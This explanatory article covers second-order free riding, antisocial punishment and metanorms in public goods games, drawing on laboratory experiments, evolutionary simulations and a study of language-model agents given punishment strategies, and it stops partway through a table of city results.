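# Second-order free riding and antisocial punishment among learning agents

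## Why enforcing a rule is itself a public good

Second-order free riding and antisocial punishment are two ways in which a group can fail at enforcing its own rules. Both occur in groups with no police force, court or manager, where members must punish rule-breakers themselves, at a loss to themselves. Second-order free riding means keeping the rules but leaving the punishing to others. Antisocial punishment means punishing people who have kept the rules. Social scientists and biologists first studied both problems in human groups and in simulations of simple agents that copy one another. Computer scientists have since found them among AI agents that learn by trial and error, and recently among language models that play the same games in text.

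### The public goods game

Much of this work uses one experiment, the public goods game. Each of $n$ players receives $E$ tokens and decides how many to put into a common project. The experimenter multiplies the total by a factor $r$ and divides the result equally among all players, including those who put in nothing. If player $i$ contributes $c_i$ tokens, her payoff is

$$\pi_i = E - c_i + \frac{r}{n}\sum_j c_j$$

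The game is a dilemma when $1 < r < n$, because each contributed token then produces a gain for the group as a whole but returns less than one token to the contributor.

Herrmann, Thoni and Gachter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, used groups of four with 20 tokens each, and every token contributed to the group project paid 0.4 tokens to each member ($r = 1.6$). If nobody contributes, everyone ends the round with 20. If everyone contributes everything, the project holds 80 tokens and each player earns 32. If one player keeps his tokens while the other three contribute all of theirs, the project pays 24 to each of the four, so the contributors end with 24 and the free rider with 44. (Pfattheicher and Keller (2014) give the same example in *Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment*.) The free rider has 12 tokens more than the 32 he would have had as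 a contributor, and he gains the same 12 whatever the others do.

A punishment stage follows. The players see what everyone contributed, and each may spend tokens to reduce the payoff of any other player. If $p_{ij}$ is what player $i$ spends on punishing player $j$, and each token spent removes three, the payoff becomes

$$\pi_i = E - c_i + \frac{r}{n}\sum_j c_j - \sum_j p_{ij} - 3\sum_j p_{ji}$$

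Suppose one of the three contributors spends five tokens to punish the free rider. Her payoff falls from 24 to 19, and his falls by 15, from 44 to 29, which is three tokens less than he would have earned by contributing. If she had spent four, he would have earned 32 either way. If the punishment leads him to contribute from then on, each of the other three players earns 32 a round instead of 24, a gain of 8.

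The cost of deterring a free rider depends on the rules of the experiment. In *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment*, a more recent experiment with the same contribution stage, each unit spent on punishment removed 10 per cent of the target's earnings for the round. Three units would have been enough to make free riding unprofitable for someone who earned 44.

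### Lasting groups and strangers

Whether punishing is worth the five tokens depends on whether the players will meet again. Herrmann and colleagues kept their groups together for ten rounds. If a contributor's punishment in the first round permanently reforms the free rider, she gains 8 extra tokens in each of the nine remaining rounds, or 72 in total. Even if punishment has only a one in ten chance of working, her expected return is 7.2 tokens, which is more than the five she spends.

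But the other two contributors collect the same 72 and pay nothing. Each of the three would rather punish than see nobody do it, but would prefer that one of the others did. Game theorists call this a volunteer's dilemma, and *The Evolution of Punishment in n-Player Public Goods Games* (Raihani and Bshary, 2011) interprets punishment in the public goods game this way. *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors* (Diekmann and Przepiorka, 2015) gives the condition that the benefit $U$ each player gets from the punishment must exceed the cost $K$ of providing it alone.

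How often will somebody volunteer? If the players cannot talk and all face the same costs, the natural solution is for each to punish with some probability $p$, set so that acting and waiting are equally good. Acting yields $U - K$ for certain. Waiting yields $U$ if at least one of the other $n-1$ potential punishers acts. Setting the two equal gives

$$p = 1 - \left(\frac{K}{U}\right)^{1/(n-1)}$$

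which falls as the number of potential punishers grows. Przepiorka and Diekmann (2018), in *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement*, work this out for a cost of 25 and a benefit of 50. With two potential punishers each acts half the time. With five, each acts about 16 per cent of the time, and the chance that anyone at all acts drops from 75 to 58 per cent. In their laboratory, with 252 students, people did punish less readily in the larger groups.

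For the three contributors in the worked example, the formula predicts too little punishment late in the game and more than is needed early on. With one round left, the benefit is 8 and the cost 5, so each contributor punishes about 21 per cent of the time and the free rider goes unpunished in roughly half of cases. With nine rounds left, and supposing that the contributors have only this one chance to punish, each does so about 74 per cent of the time. The free rider then almost never escapes punishment, but in 83 per cent of cases two or three contributors punish him at once, when one would have been enough.

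Small differences between players make it more likely that someone enforces a rule and that only one person does. In an experiment by Diekmann and Przepiorka, one member of a group of four could steal half the endowment of each of the other three. Any victim could pay to undo the theft for everyone. When undoing it was worth the cost and all three victims paid the same, someone acted against 73 per cent of thefts, and exactly one person acted in 50 per cent. When one victim could act slightly more cheaply than the others, the groups left the job to that victim without discussing it, and the figures rose to 81 and 66 per cent.

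When group members never meet again, a contributor who pays five tokens to punish a free rider gets nothing back, because anything the free rider learns benefits his next group. *An Evolutionary Model of Cooperation, Fairness and Altruistic Punishment in Public Good* describes punishment in one-shot games as bringing the punisher no material benefit, direct or indirect. Diekmann and Przepiorka use the term "missing hero dilemma" for a situation in which punishing costs more than it returns, so a selfish player would never punish. In their experiment, when the cost was the same for every player and exceeded the benefit, someone still punished 44 per cent of thefts. Pfattheicher and Keller reshuffled their groups after every round, and three quarters of their 182 participants paid at least once to punish someone who had contributed less than they had. Pfattheicher and Keller attribute this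 mainly to anger.

An agent that punishes in a lasting group may do so only because punishing raises its own later payoff. If it punishes among strangers, its own payoff in the game cannot be the reason. Perhaps the designer gives it a bonus for punishing, other agents penalise it for standing by, or it imitates human habits. A finding from a fixed group of four is therefore weak evidence about a large open population in which agents deal with each other only once.

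The investment argument also fails if players are perfectly selfish and far-sighted and know which round is last. Nobody can profit from punishing in the last round, so free riders would keep their tokens then without fear. That removes the reason to punish in the round before, and so on back to the start. The punisher's 72 tokens therefore depend on a free rider who reacts to what has happened to him and does not reason backwards from the end of the game. Learning agents mostly do react this way.

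### The second-order free rider

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that self-interested people in a large group will not work for a common goal unless each of them faces a private reward for joining in or a private penalty for staying out, which he called a selective incentive. Oliver (1980), in *Rewards and Punishments as Selective Incentives for Collective Action*, stated the general problem this leaves open. Somebody has to supply the incentive, and supplying it is also a public good, so people can free ride on those who do. For example, strikers who threaten a strikebreaker spend their own time and run their own risks, but every worker gains if the strike holds.

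Two other critics of Olson, Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer, had rejected selective incentives altogether for this reason. They argued that if nobody will rationally contribute to the goal, nobody will rationally contribute to enforcing it. Oliver replied that the two decisions have different costs and returns, so one can be worth making when the other is not. The four-player game supports her argument. A contributed token returns only 0.4 to its owner, which is always a loss, whereas five tokens spent on punishment may return 8 in every later round.

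In his 1986 paper *The Provision of a Sanctioning System as a Public Good*, the social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi distinguished elementary cooperation, which is contributing to a public good, from instrumental cooperation, which is contributing to a system that sanctions those who do not. He argued that people in a large group cannot make each other cooperate directly, so cooperation depends on their willingness to contribute to the sanctioning system.

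A second-order free rider is a player who contributes to the public good but leaves the cost of punishing to others. The two contributors who watch while the third spends her five tokens are second-order free riders, and each ends that round with 24 tokens to her 19. Both have fully complied with the original rule, which is part of why the problem is so hard to solve.

Oliver also noticed that punishment costs less the better it works, because a reward has to go to everyone who cooperates, while a punishment goes only to those who don't. This makes punishment much better at protecting existing cooperation than at getting it started. In the worked example, dealing with one free rider costs five tokens, two cost ten, and three cost 15. With three free riders, the only remaining contributor has earned just 8 tokens from the project and cannot afford to punish them all.

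Successful enforcement also doesn't sustain itself. Oliver observed that when a group can tolerate a few defectors, as with vaccination, enforcement tends to lapse once cooperation is high enough, defection returns, and enforcement becomes worthwhile again. *Evolution of sanctioning systems and opting out of games of life* (Sasaki, Uchida and colleagues, 2014) describes a version of this in evolving populations. When everyone contributes, punishers have nobody to punish and earn the same as non-punishers. Their share of the population can then shrink by chance, leaving few people to resist free riders who appear later.

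One remedy is to punish the second-order free riders too, a rule that the political scientist Robert Axelrod called a metanorm. Oliver had already allowed for such chains of incentives. Her example is a charity campaign that rewards business leaders with luncheons and public thanks for pressing their employees to donate. But Sasaki and colleagues point out that the same problem recurs one level up, since punishing the non-punishers also requires someone to make a sacrifice. Another remedy is pool punishment, in which players pay into an enforcement fund before anyone has broken a rule.

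The second-order problem may also be easier than the first. Heckathorn (1989), in *Collective Action and the Second-Order Free-Rider Problem*, found cooperation in sanctioning surprisingly robust compared with cooperation in the underlying task, and concluded that hypocrisy may help collective action start. The worked example suggests how, since a free rider gains as much as an honest contributor from making someone else contribute. If two of the four players free ride, each of them earns 36. If one of them spends five tokens to force the other to contribute, his earnings rise to 44 a round while he still keeps his own 20 tokens.

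### When punishment goes wrong

So far punishment has landed on the right person, in the right amount, and ended there. None of this is guaranteed.

Herrmann and colleagues define antisocial punishment as punishing someone who contributed as much as the punisher or more. If the free rider with 44 tokens spends five of them to punish a contributor, he drops to 39 and she drops from 24 to 9. She would have had 36 if she had kept her tokens, so if only contributors are punished this way, contributing leaves her 27 tokens worse off instead of 12. The definition is based on contributions, not motives. It therefore also covers a full contributor who punishes another full contributor for not helping to enforce the rule, even though the punisher may be trying to uphold it.

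Counter-punishment is punishment aimed at someone because that person punished first. Suppose the free rider, who has 29 tokens after losing 15, spends five to punish his punisher. He is left with 24, and she falls from 19 to 4. Punishing him has now cost her 20 tokens instead of five, and even if he reforms afterwards, she needs three rounds to recover them instead of one. The whole group holds 76 tokens, less than the 80 it would have had if nobody had contributed anything. If each retaliation provokes another, the result is a feud. Oliver had warned of retaliation, and also that people who have been punished may lose interest in helping the group.

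Overpunishment is punishment that costs the group more than the resulting cooperation is worth. Suppose all three contributors each spend five tokens punishing the same free rider. They pay 15 and he loses 45, so the group loses 60 tokens. If he then starts contributing, the group gains only 12 tokens a round (the others gain 24 between them and he gives up 12), so it needs five rounds to recover the loss. Even if only one contributor punishes him, the group loses 20 tokens and needs two rounds to recover them. With one round left, a lone punisher can gain 8 tokens for the 5 spent, but the group as a whole still loses more than it gains.

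### How agents learn whether to punish

A learning agent changes its behaviour with experience. The agents in this field learn by imitation, by reinforcement learning or by reading past play in a prompt, and the same payoffs can change their behaviour in different ways.

An agent that learns by imitation compares its earnings with another agent's and tends to copy whoever earned more, so only relative earnings matter. Suppose the worked example runs for ten rounds, with one punishment in the first round and full cooperation afterwards. The punisher ends with 307 tokens, the two contributors who did not punish have 312 each, and the reformed free rider has 317. Without any punishment, the punisher would have had 240. Punishing therefore gains her 67 tokens but leaves her last in her group, so an agent that copies its more successful neighbours will not copy her. The outcome can change if agents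 interact only with fixed neighbours. In the simulations of *Punish, but not too hard* (2010), adding punishers to a population that mixed at random did not rescue cooperation, because the punishers bore an extra cost. On a fixed network, punishing cooperators could form clusters away from non-punishing cooperators and avoid competing with them directly.

Reinforcement learning works by trial and error: the agent tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that brought it more reward. It need not care whether its neighbours did better still, which makes punishing easier to learn. However, the punisher loses the 5 tokens immediately, while the gain of 8 per round comes later, if at all. Suppose the agent values a token one round ahead at a fraction $\gamma$ of a token now, and the group lasts indefinitely. Punishing is then worthwhile if $8\gamma/(1-\gamma) > 5$, that is, if $\gamma$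 is above about 0.38. That threshold is not demanding, but it assumes that the free rider reforms after one punishment. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several agents train at once in a shared environment, the free rider is also learning and may need many punishments before its behaviour shifts, and until then the punisher experiences only the loss of tokens.

Language-model agents in these games usually do not change internally between rounds. The experimenter's program writes the history of play into the prompt, and the model's next move depends on that history, so deleting it would erase what the model has learned from the game. The model has also learned from human writing in training, very likely including accounts of public goods experiments. If it punishes a free rider in the first round, it cannot have learned to do so from playing the game.

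Comparing such different agents requires checking what each experiment allowed. If punishing does not reduce the punisher's own payoff, nobody has a reason to leave it to others, and the second-order problem does not arise. If a designer rewards an agent for punishing, the experiment can show what punishment achieves, but not whether agents would take it up unprompted. Many models let agents punish only free riders, which rules out antisocial punishment by assumption. Experiments also differ in whether targets can retaliate and whether they know who punished them. Herrmann and colleagues did not tell participants who had punished them, so anyone who wanted revenge had to guess, and high contributors were the most likely suspects. Finally, agents may misread each other's behaviour. In a group where all four contribute, a single misread contribution can lead to a five-token punishment of someone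 who did nothing wrong, leaving her with 17 tokens, three fewer than if the project had never existed.

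## Axelrod's metanorms game: punishing those who fail to punish

Axelrod tested the metanorm in a computer simulation, published in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986). He wanted to know whether simple agents would come to follow a rule that only they could enforce, and whether a second rule against failing to punish violators would help. In *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, Galan and Izquierdo (2005) rebuilt the simulation from his description and ran it for much longer. They confirmed his result for the first rule alone but overturned his result for the metanorm.

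### The norms game

The game has twenty agents, each with two traits, boldness and vengefulness. Each trait takes one of eight evenly spaced values from 0 to 1. In every round, each agent gets one opportunity to defect, which here means breaking the rule. For each opportunity, the program draws a new probability $S$, between 0 and 1, that any given other agent would see the defection. The agent knows $S$ and defects if its boldness is greater than $S$, so bolder agents accept a higher risk of being seen.

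An agent that defects gains 3 points, and each of the other 19 agents loses 1. Complying changes nobody's score. If everyone always defects, each agent gains 3 points and loses 19, ending the round at −16 rather than the 0 it would have if nobody defected. Each agent that sees a defection punishes it with a probability equal to its own vengefulness. The punisher loses 2 points and the defector loses 9.

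After four rounds, the program totals each agent's score and creates a new generation. Agents at least one standard deviation above the average leave two offspring, those at least one standard deviation below it leave none, and the rest leave one. Offspring inherit both traits, with occasional random mutations. This is a form of learning by imitation, so only relative scores matter.

Punishment can deter defection in this game. Against 19 fully vengeful agents, a defection with $S = 0.5$ earns the defector 3 points but brings an expected loss of 85.5 from punishment. But vengefulness lowers an agent's own score. An agent that punishes a lone defector ends up ahead of the defector but 2 points behind every agent that didn't punish. When defection is common, the punisher falls behind the defectors as well. If all the others always defect, a fully vengeful agent loses an average of 19 points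 a round by punishing them, while each of them loses only 4.5 points from its punishment. Vengefulness therefore declines, and once it is low enough, bolder agents score higher.

Axelrod ran this version five times for 100 generations and got three quite different outcomes, but he concluded that the norm would collapse most of the time. Galan and Izquierdo ran it 1,000 times for up to a million generations and found that the norm did collapse most of the time.

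### The metanorm and the regress

In Axelrod's second version, an agent that sees a defection and doesn't punish it can itself be punished. Each of the 18 remaining agents notices the lapse with the same probability $S$ and punishes it with a probability equal to its own vengefulness. The punisher again loses 2 points and takes 9 from the target. If the average vengefulness is $V$, an agent that lets a defection pass expects to lose $18 \times 9 \times S V = 162\,SV$ points, whereas it would have lost 2 by punishing the defector. When $S$ and $V$ are both one half, the expected loss is 40.5 points. The norm took hold in all five of Axelrod's runs, and he concluded that metanorms can prevent defection if the starting conditions are favourable enough.

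But an agent who punishes a non-punisher also loses 2 points, so the second-order problem returns one level up. Someone would have to give up points to punish those who fail to punish non-punishers, and so on without end. Sasaki and colleagues point out that offenders also become harder to recognise at each step. A player who contributes, punishes free riders and neglects only the last duty in the chain looks almost exactly like a perfect enforcer. That last duty also rarely arises. If one agent in ten fails at each level, each level has a tenth as many offences to punish as the one below. Enforcing the higher levels therefore takes few points, but an agent who neglects to do so will seldom be punished.

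Axelrod stopped the regress by using a single trait, vengefulness, to make agents as likely to punish non-punishers as defectors. He recognised that without this link, agents could first stop punishing non-punishers and then, once nobody was doing so, safely stop punishing defectors too. Galan and Izquierdo likewise think it unlikely that the norm could last without the link. Because of the link, the simulation contains no agents that punish defectors but ignore non-punishers, even though the regress argument implies that such agents would do well.

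People do not seem to have a single trait that leads them to punish both free riders and those who fail to punish free riders. In *Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, Toko Kiyonari and Pat Barclay (2008) ran three experiments in which participants played a cooperative game and could then reward or punish one another, including for earlier rewards and punishments. Participants supported those who had rewarded cooperators, but they did not punish people who had failed to punish free riders or reward people who had punished them. The sociologists Toshio Yamagishi and Nobuyuki Takahashi made the same point with an everyday example, noting that people may grumble at someone who comes late to a meeting but seldom grumble at colleagues who don't complain about it.

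### Why the norm collapses in the long run

Galan and Izquierdo ran the metanorms game 1,000 times with Axelrod's own settings. After 100 generations the norm was in place in almost every run, as Axelrod had found, but over the long term it usually collapsed. Favourable starting conditions only delayed the collapse. Mutation can turn any population into any other, so the share of time the simulation eventually spends in each state does not depend on where it began.

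To see why, they treated the two traits as continuous and found that only two populations can resist a single mutant. In one, every agent is fully bold and none is vengeful. In the other, every agent is fully vengeful and has a boldness of 4/169, or about 2.4 per cent. This fraction follows from the payoffs. A defector gains 3 points and takes 1 from everyone else, which puts it 4 points ahead of each of them. It then expects to lose $171S$ to punishment, while each of the others expects to spend $2S$ punishing it. Defecting therefore gives it an advantage as long as $4 > 169S$.

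Agents in this second population defect only when almost nobody can see them, so almost nobody can see a bystander who ignores the defection either. On average, an agent that notices a defection and ignores it loses about 2.6 points to metanorm punishment, compared with the 2 points it would have lost by punishing the defector. If boldness drops by only a quarter, ignoring a defection loses fewer points than punishing it. Vengefulness then falls, which makes ignoring defections even safer, and eventually boldness improves an agent's score again.

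In the simulation, boldness is either 0 or at least 1/7, so it can't be 2.4 per cent. An agent with a boldness of 0 never defects. In a population of such agents, vengefulness has no effect on anyone's score, so it drifts at random. Sasaki and colleagues describe the same drift in populations where everyone contributes. If vengefulness happens to be low when a bold mutant appears, nothing stops the mutant's offspring from taking over.

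Axelrod's mutation rate produces about one mutation per generation in the whole population. When Galan and Izquierdo cut the rate to about one mutation every eight generations, the norm collapsed sooner and recovered less often. Frequent mutants had helped preserve the norm because they kept breaking it while the others were still vengeful enough to punish them.

Raising the reward for defecting from 3 points to 10 also helped the norm, which then held in almost all runs. Agents now risk defecting when $S$ is as high as 11/169, or 6.5 per cent, so others catch bystanders more often, and a bystander who ignores a defection loses about 7 points instead of 2.6. With a metanorm, a rule that people are more tempted to break can be easier to enforce because enforcers get more practice.

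Weakening the metanorm had the opposite effect. Under Axelrod's payoffs, an agent can gain at most 3 points a round by defecting but could in principle lose 3,078 for failing to punish. Galan and Izquierdo thought it more realistic for people to react mildly to non-punishers, so they divided by ten the points that both the punisher and the punished lose in metanorm punishment. At the old stable point, an agent then loses about 0.26 points for ignoring a defection but still loses 2 for punishing it. The norm collapsed quickly and did not come back.

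They also replaced Axelrod's selection rule with three others that favour successful agents. Under one of them, the program repeatedly picks two agents at random and copies the one with the higher score. The norm again collapsed quickly, because this rule leaves more to chance and so makes vengefulness drift faster.

No real group keeps the same structure for anything close to a million generations. Galan and Izquierdo reply that the model doesn't fix how long a generation lasts, and that whether a metanorm can prevent collapse, rather than just postpone it, is a question about the long run. The objection also has little force against the results for the milder metanorm or the alternative selection rule, because the norm failed early in both cases. Axelrod's positive result depends on severe penalties for failing to punish as well as on the link between the two levels.

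### Paying for enforcement in advance

Second-order free riders are hard to punish partly because nobody can tell them from punishers until someone breaks the rule. Pool punishment removes this difficulty because players pay into a punishment fund beforehand, so anyone who hasn't paid is visible even if every player then contributes to the public good.

*Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* (Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues, 2010) compared pool punishment with peer punishment in populations that learn by imitation. Pool punishment could win out if the fund was also used to punish those who had not paid into it. In slides on this work, Sigmund adds that pool punishment emerged only when players were free to stay out of the game. In a compulsory game full of free riders, the first player to pay for enforcement becomes the poorest. If players can opt out for a small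 fixed income, they leave a game that free riders have ruined, and a few contributors and punishers then have a chance to start again.

*Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders* (Perc, 2012) puts the players on a square grid, where they play in overlapping groups of five and copy their neighbours. Punishers contribute to the public good and also pay $\beta$ into the fund. Free riders pay a fine $\gamma$. Second-order free riders, who contribute to the public good but not to the fund, pay only a fraction $\delta$ of that fine. Punishers and second-order free riders earn the same from the public good, so the competition between them depends on whether the fine $\delta\gamma$ is larger than the payment $\beta$.

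With $\beta = 1$ and $\delta = 0.5$, the threshold is a fine of 2. At a fine of 1.99, the second-order free riders displaced all the punishers, and the reverse happened at 2.01. The fund could cover its costs only in populations without second-order free riders, but in some conditions it stayed solvent even when ordinary free riders made up half the population.

Perc makes this easier than it would be in practice, because free riders and second-order free riders are fined even when the fund has too little money to impose the fines. He acknowledges that unconditional punishment is a simplification, and checks the fund's balance separately. The model shows how large the fine on non-payers must be, but not how a fund that is short of money could collect it.

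Like Axelrod's metanorms game, pool punishment links the two levels of punishment. A single payment funds the punishment of both free riders and non-payers, so a player cannot support the first and skip the second. Sasaki and colleagues object that this is circular, since the fund enforces the rule that creates it. The rule can sustain itself once most people pay, but something else has to get the first people to pay.

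The fund also costs money when nobody misbehaves. If each of the four players in the worked example paid one token a round, the group would spend 40 tokens over ten rounds. A single five-token punishment costs the group 20 tokens and may never need repeating.

People seem willing to pay this cost. In *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment to maintain the commons*, Arne Traulsen, Torsten Röhl and Manfred Milinski (2012) let participants choose between the two systems. When pool punishment also punished second-order free riders, most participants chose it, even though they had to pay for it when there were no free riders. Kiyonari and Barclay's participants would not punish non-punishers themselves. The two experiments differ too much to compare directly, but people may well support an institution that punishes non-punishers even if they would not do so in person.

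Another way to spread the cost is to choose punishers at random. In *Probabilistic sharing solves the problem of costly punishment*, Chen, Szolnoki and Perc (2014) simulated groups in which a randomly chosen share of the contributors had to punish every free rider and split the cost. In one set of simulations on a grid, free riding disappeared when half the contributors were chosen. When all of them had to punish every time, the cost was too high for them to survive and the free riders won. But contributors in this model can't refuse to punish when chosen, so it leaves out the choice that creates second-order free riding.

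### Refusing to help free riders

All the remedies so far require someone to give up part of their payoff so that others can be punished. In 2004 Panchanathan and Boyd, in *Indirect reciprocity can stabilize cooperation without the second-order free rider problem*, proposed a sanction that lets the punisher keep that payoff. Their players first decide whether to contribute to a public good and then enter a long phase of mutual aid, in which members occasionally need help and others can give it by reducing their own payoff. Players who did not contribute lose their good reputation, and the others refuse to help them.

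Suppose a favour costs the giver five tokens and is worth 15 to the recipient. Refusing a free rider the favour leaves him 15 tokens worse off, the same loss as the five-token punishment in the worked example, but the player who refuses keeps five tokens instead of losing them. Contributors therefore have no reason to leave the sanctioning to others, because the extra cost now falls on anyone who keeps helping free riders.

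This works only if the group has something valuable to withhold, which strangers who meet for a single public goods game lack. The players also need to know who contributed, and they have to distinguish a justified refusal from stinginess, because a player who never helps anyone gives up even less than one who refuses only free riders. In a reply, *Second-order free-riding problem solved?* (2005), the political scientist James Fowler argued that Panchanathan and Boyd had left out players who contribute to the public good and then give no aid, and that cooperation unravels when such players enter the population. These players prosper unless refusing a deserving member damages their reputation enough to lose them future help. In that case, the others can sanction stinginess the same way they sanction free riding, by withholding help.

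### Language-model agents with a metanorm in the prompt

Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (*Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, 2025) gave language-model agents the metanorm. Their agents face a Diner's Dilemma, in which a group agrees to split the restaurant bill and each member chooses between a budget meal and a more expensive premium meal that everyone prefers. Ordering the premium meal counts as defecting. In a group of four, an agent that orders it pays only a quarter of the extra cost.

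The prompt assigns each agent one of four strategies, which come from a mathematical model that Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson published in 1992:

- A cooperator-punisher always orders the budget meal and punishes defectors.
- An easy-going cooperator always orders the budget meal and never punishes, which makes it a second-order free rider.
- A reluctant cooperator defects until someone punishes it, and cooperates from then on without punishing others.
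- A moralist cooperates and punishes defectors, non-punishers and those who fail to punish non-punishers.

The moralist strategy deals with the regress much as Axelrod's model does, by making punishment at every level part of one disposition. Boyd and Richerson's *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups* shows that a rule that also punishes those who don't enforce it can keep almost any behaviour in place, whether or not it does the group any good.

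Eight agents, all running on Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, ate in two groups of four for ten rounds. Punishment took the form of a scolding that lowered both agents' scores. After each round an agent compared its score with that of a randomly chosen other agent and might take over the other's strategy. The probability of switching was

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\pi_B - \pi_A)}}$$

where $\pi_A$ is the agent's own score and $\pi_B$ the other's. If the other agent was 3 points ahead, the chance was 95 per cent.

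Warnakulasuriya and colleagues tried two starting mixtures and ran three simulations with each. In the first, the prompt gave no point values for punishment. In the second, a punished agent lost three points for each point the punisher spent, and in the third it lost six.

| Points lost per point spent | Start: 3 moralists, 2 cooperator-punishers, 2 reluctant, 1 easy-going | Start: 2 moralists, 2 cooperator-punishers, 3 reluctant, 1 easy-going |
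|---|---|---|
| Not stated | Reluctant cooperators take over by the second round | Reluctant cooperators dominate |
| 3 | Moralists and cooperator-punishers coexist | All agents become moralists |
| 6 | All agents become moralists | Moralists and cooperator-punishers alternate |

Stating the costs reversed the outcome in both mixtures, probably because of how the agents kept score. When the prompt gave no figures, the language model had to set the number of points lost to a scolding, and Warnakulasuriya and colleagues suggest that it chose penalties too small to outweigh the gain from defecting. The figures did not make the agents more willing to punish, since they punished according to their instructions in all conditions, but did change which strategy scored higher and was therefore worth copying.

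The simulations provide little evidence on whether the metanorm itself helped. Moralists took over completely at a ratio of three in one mixture and at six in the other, so harsher penalties had no consistent effect. Once every agent cooperates and punishes, moralists and cooperator-punishers earn the same, and their proportions change by chance, just as vengefulness does in Axelrod's game when nobody defects. Each condition also had only one run of ten rounds. Warnakulasuriya and colleagues call their results preliminary and say the findings need longer, more systematic tests.

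Many more runs would not show whether language models would choose to enforce a metanorm, because the strategies were assigned. The model picked the meal its strategy required 100 per cent of the time, which shows that it can follow a short instruction. An agent instructed to punish non-punishers never has to decide whether punishing is worthwhile, and the switching formula, not the language model, determines when it changes strategy. The instructions also guarantee that punishment works, since a reluctant cooperator cooperates permanently after its first scolding. None of the four strategies allows an agent to retaliate or to punish someone for cooperating, so a feud could not have started in any of the six simulations.

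## Peer punishment in sixteen cities: who pays and who is punished

Unlike the agents in Axelrod's simulation, people in laboratory experiments decide for themselves whether to punish, and they can punish anyone, including those who contributed more than they did. Economists have found that people punish far more often than they would if they were purely self-interested. In some cities, however, people punished cooperators as much as free riders.

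### Partners and strangers in Zurich

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (2000) had 112 students in Zurich play the public goods game in groups of four, with the same 20 tokens and 0.4 return as in the worked example. Some were "partners", who stayed in one group for ten rounds, and the others were "strangers", whom the computer reshuffled into new groups every round. Everyone played ten rounds with a punishment stage and ten without.

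In the punishment stage, a player could assign up to ten points to each other group member, and each point took away 10 per cent of what the target had earned that round. The first two points cost the punisher one token each. Later points cost more, and ten points cost 30 tokens in total.

The partners contributed an average of 17.0 tokens with punishment and 7.5 without it. In the last round, the averages were 18.2 and 3.2. The strangers contributed 11.5 tokens with punishment and 3.7 without. If all the players had been selfish and far-sighted, and had known this about each other, they would have contributed nothing and punished nobody. In the sessions that began without punishment, contributions jumped in the first round that allowed it, before anyone had been punished, so the threat was enough to raise them.

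Most of the punishment fell on free riders. A partner who contributed at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points and lost about two thirds of the round's earnings. Players who contributed more than average were punished much less, and their punishment did not increase with the size of their contribution. Low contributors who were punished usually gave more in the next round. Partners did so in 89 per cent of cases and strangers in 78 per cent, and the average increase was about four tokens.

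Punishment by strangers mostly benefited other people, since each punisher had only about a 13 per cent chance of being grouped with the same free rider in the next round. Strangers still punished often, and so did participants in further sessions where nobody met the same person twice. Fehr and Gächter counted 368 cases of punishment against strangers who had contributed less than their full endowment, out of 720 individual contributions, compared with 125 out of 400 among partners. Partners needed less punishment because most of their groups settled on full cooperation, whereas the strangers never settled on a common standard.

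### Who pays for the punishment

The Zurich students knew how much punishment they had received, but not who had punished them or how much anyone else had spent. They therefore could not identify second-order free riders or enforce a metanorm against them. Even without group pressure, enough of them paid to punish.

The rising price also meant that a player who left the punishing to others increased the total cost. A lone punisher pays 16 tokens to assign seven points, but three players who split the points pay only eight tokens altogether. The average of 6.8 points could have come from one player punishing heavily or from three punishing lightly, at very different total costs.

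In Pfattheicher and Keller's experiment with strangers, a quarter of participants never punished a lower contributor. Claessens, Atkinson and Raihani (2026), in *Individual differences in motives for costly punishment*, found that a larger share never punished in representative samples of 2,010 people from Britain and the United States. Their participants made 12 decisions across six one-off games, in which another player either stole 20 pence or did nothing. The victim was the participant in five games and a third person in the sixth. The participant could then pay 10 pence to take money, usually 30 pence, from the other player.

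About 43 per cent of participants never paid to punish anyone. Of these, 72 per cent said they would have punished if it had been free, so most objected to the price rather than to punishment itself. One would expect this attitude from a second-order free rider, although these games had no lasting group that could benefit from the punishment. In a group that stays together, more people might find punishment worth the money.

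The six games also help explain why the others paid to punish. In some games, stealing left the thief richer than the victim, and in others the thief was still poorer. Someone who punishes to deter theft should punish in both cases, but someone who wants to reduce inequality should punish only when the thief ends up richer. About 13 per cent of participants exactly matched one of two inequality-reducing patterns. Only 2.5 per cent matched the patterns for deterrence, norm enforcement or revenge, and 41 per cent fitted none of the nine patterns that Claessens and colleagues defined. Deterrence had no practical use in games that ended after one move, which may be why so few people seemed to aim at it.

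A wish to reduce inequality would explain why people punish strangers. In the worked example, a contributor who spends five tokens on punishment immediately cuts the free rider's lead over her from 20 tokens to 10, whether or not she ever meets him again. Fehr and Gächter offer a related explanation, that people strongly dislike being the "sucker" who cooperates while others free ride. With either motive, the punisher can benefit the group without intending to, because the free rider is usually its richest member.

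### The same game in sixteen cities

Herrmann, Thoni and Gachter ran the game at universities in 16 cities, and researchers have since used the same design with language models. The participants were 1,120 undergraduates of similar age and social background, most of whom did not know each other. They played in fixed groups under the rules of the worked example, with ten rounds with punishment and ten without, and could spend up to ten tokens on punishing each of the other members. Herrmann and colleagues calculated the average amount players spent on antisocial punishment and, separately, on punishing people who had given less than the punisher. Both averages included players who spent nothing.

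In Boston, players spent an average of 2.74 tokens to punish someone who had contributed at least 11 tokens less than they had. If three players each spend that much on the same free rider, he loses about 25 tokens, roughly twice the 12 he gains by keeping his whole endowment. The group was therefore spending about twice as much on punishment as it needed to make free riding unprofitable.

Punishment of free riders varied only modestly in severity across the cities, but antisocial punishment varied greatly. Antisocial punishment was rare in Boston, Melbourne and Nottingham and heaviest in Muscat, Athens and Riyadh. The table gives the average contribution in each city, out of 20 tokens.

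| City | Without punishment | With punishment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 | +8.7 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 | +6.2 |
| St Gallen | 10.1 | 16.7 | +6.6 |
| Zurich | 9.3 | 16.2 | +6.9 |
| Nottingham | 6.9 | 15.0 | +8.1 |
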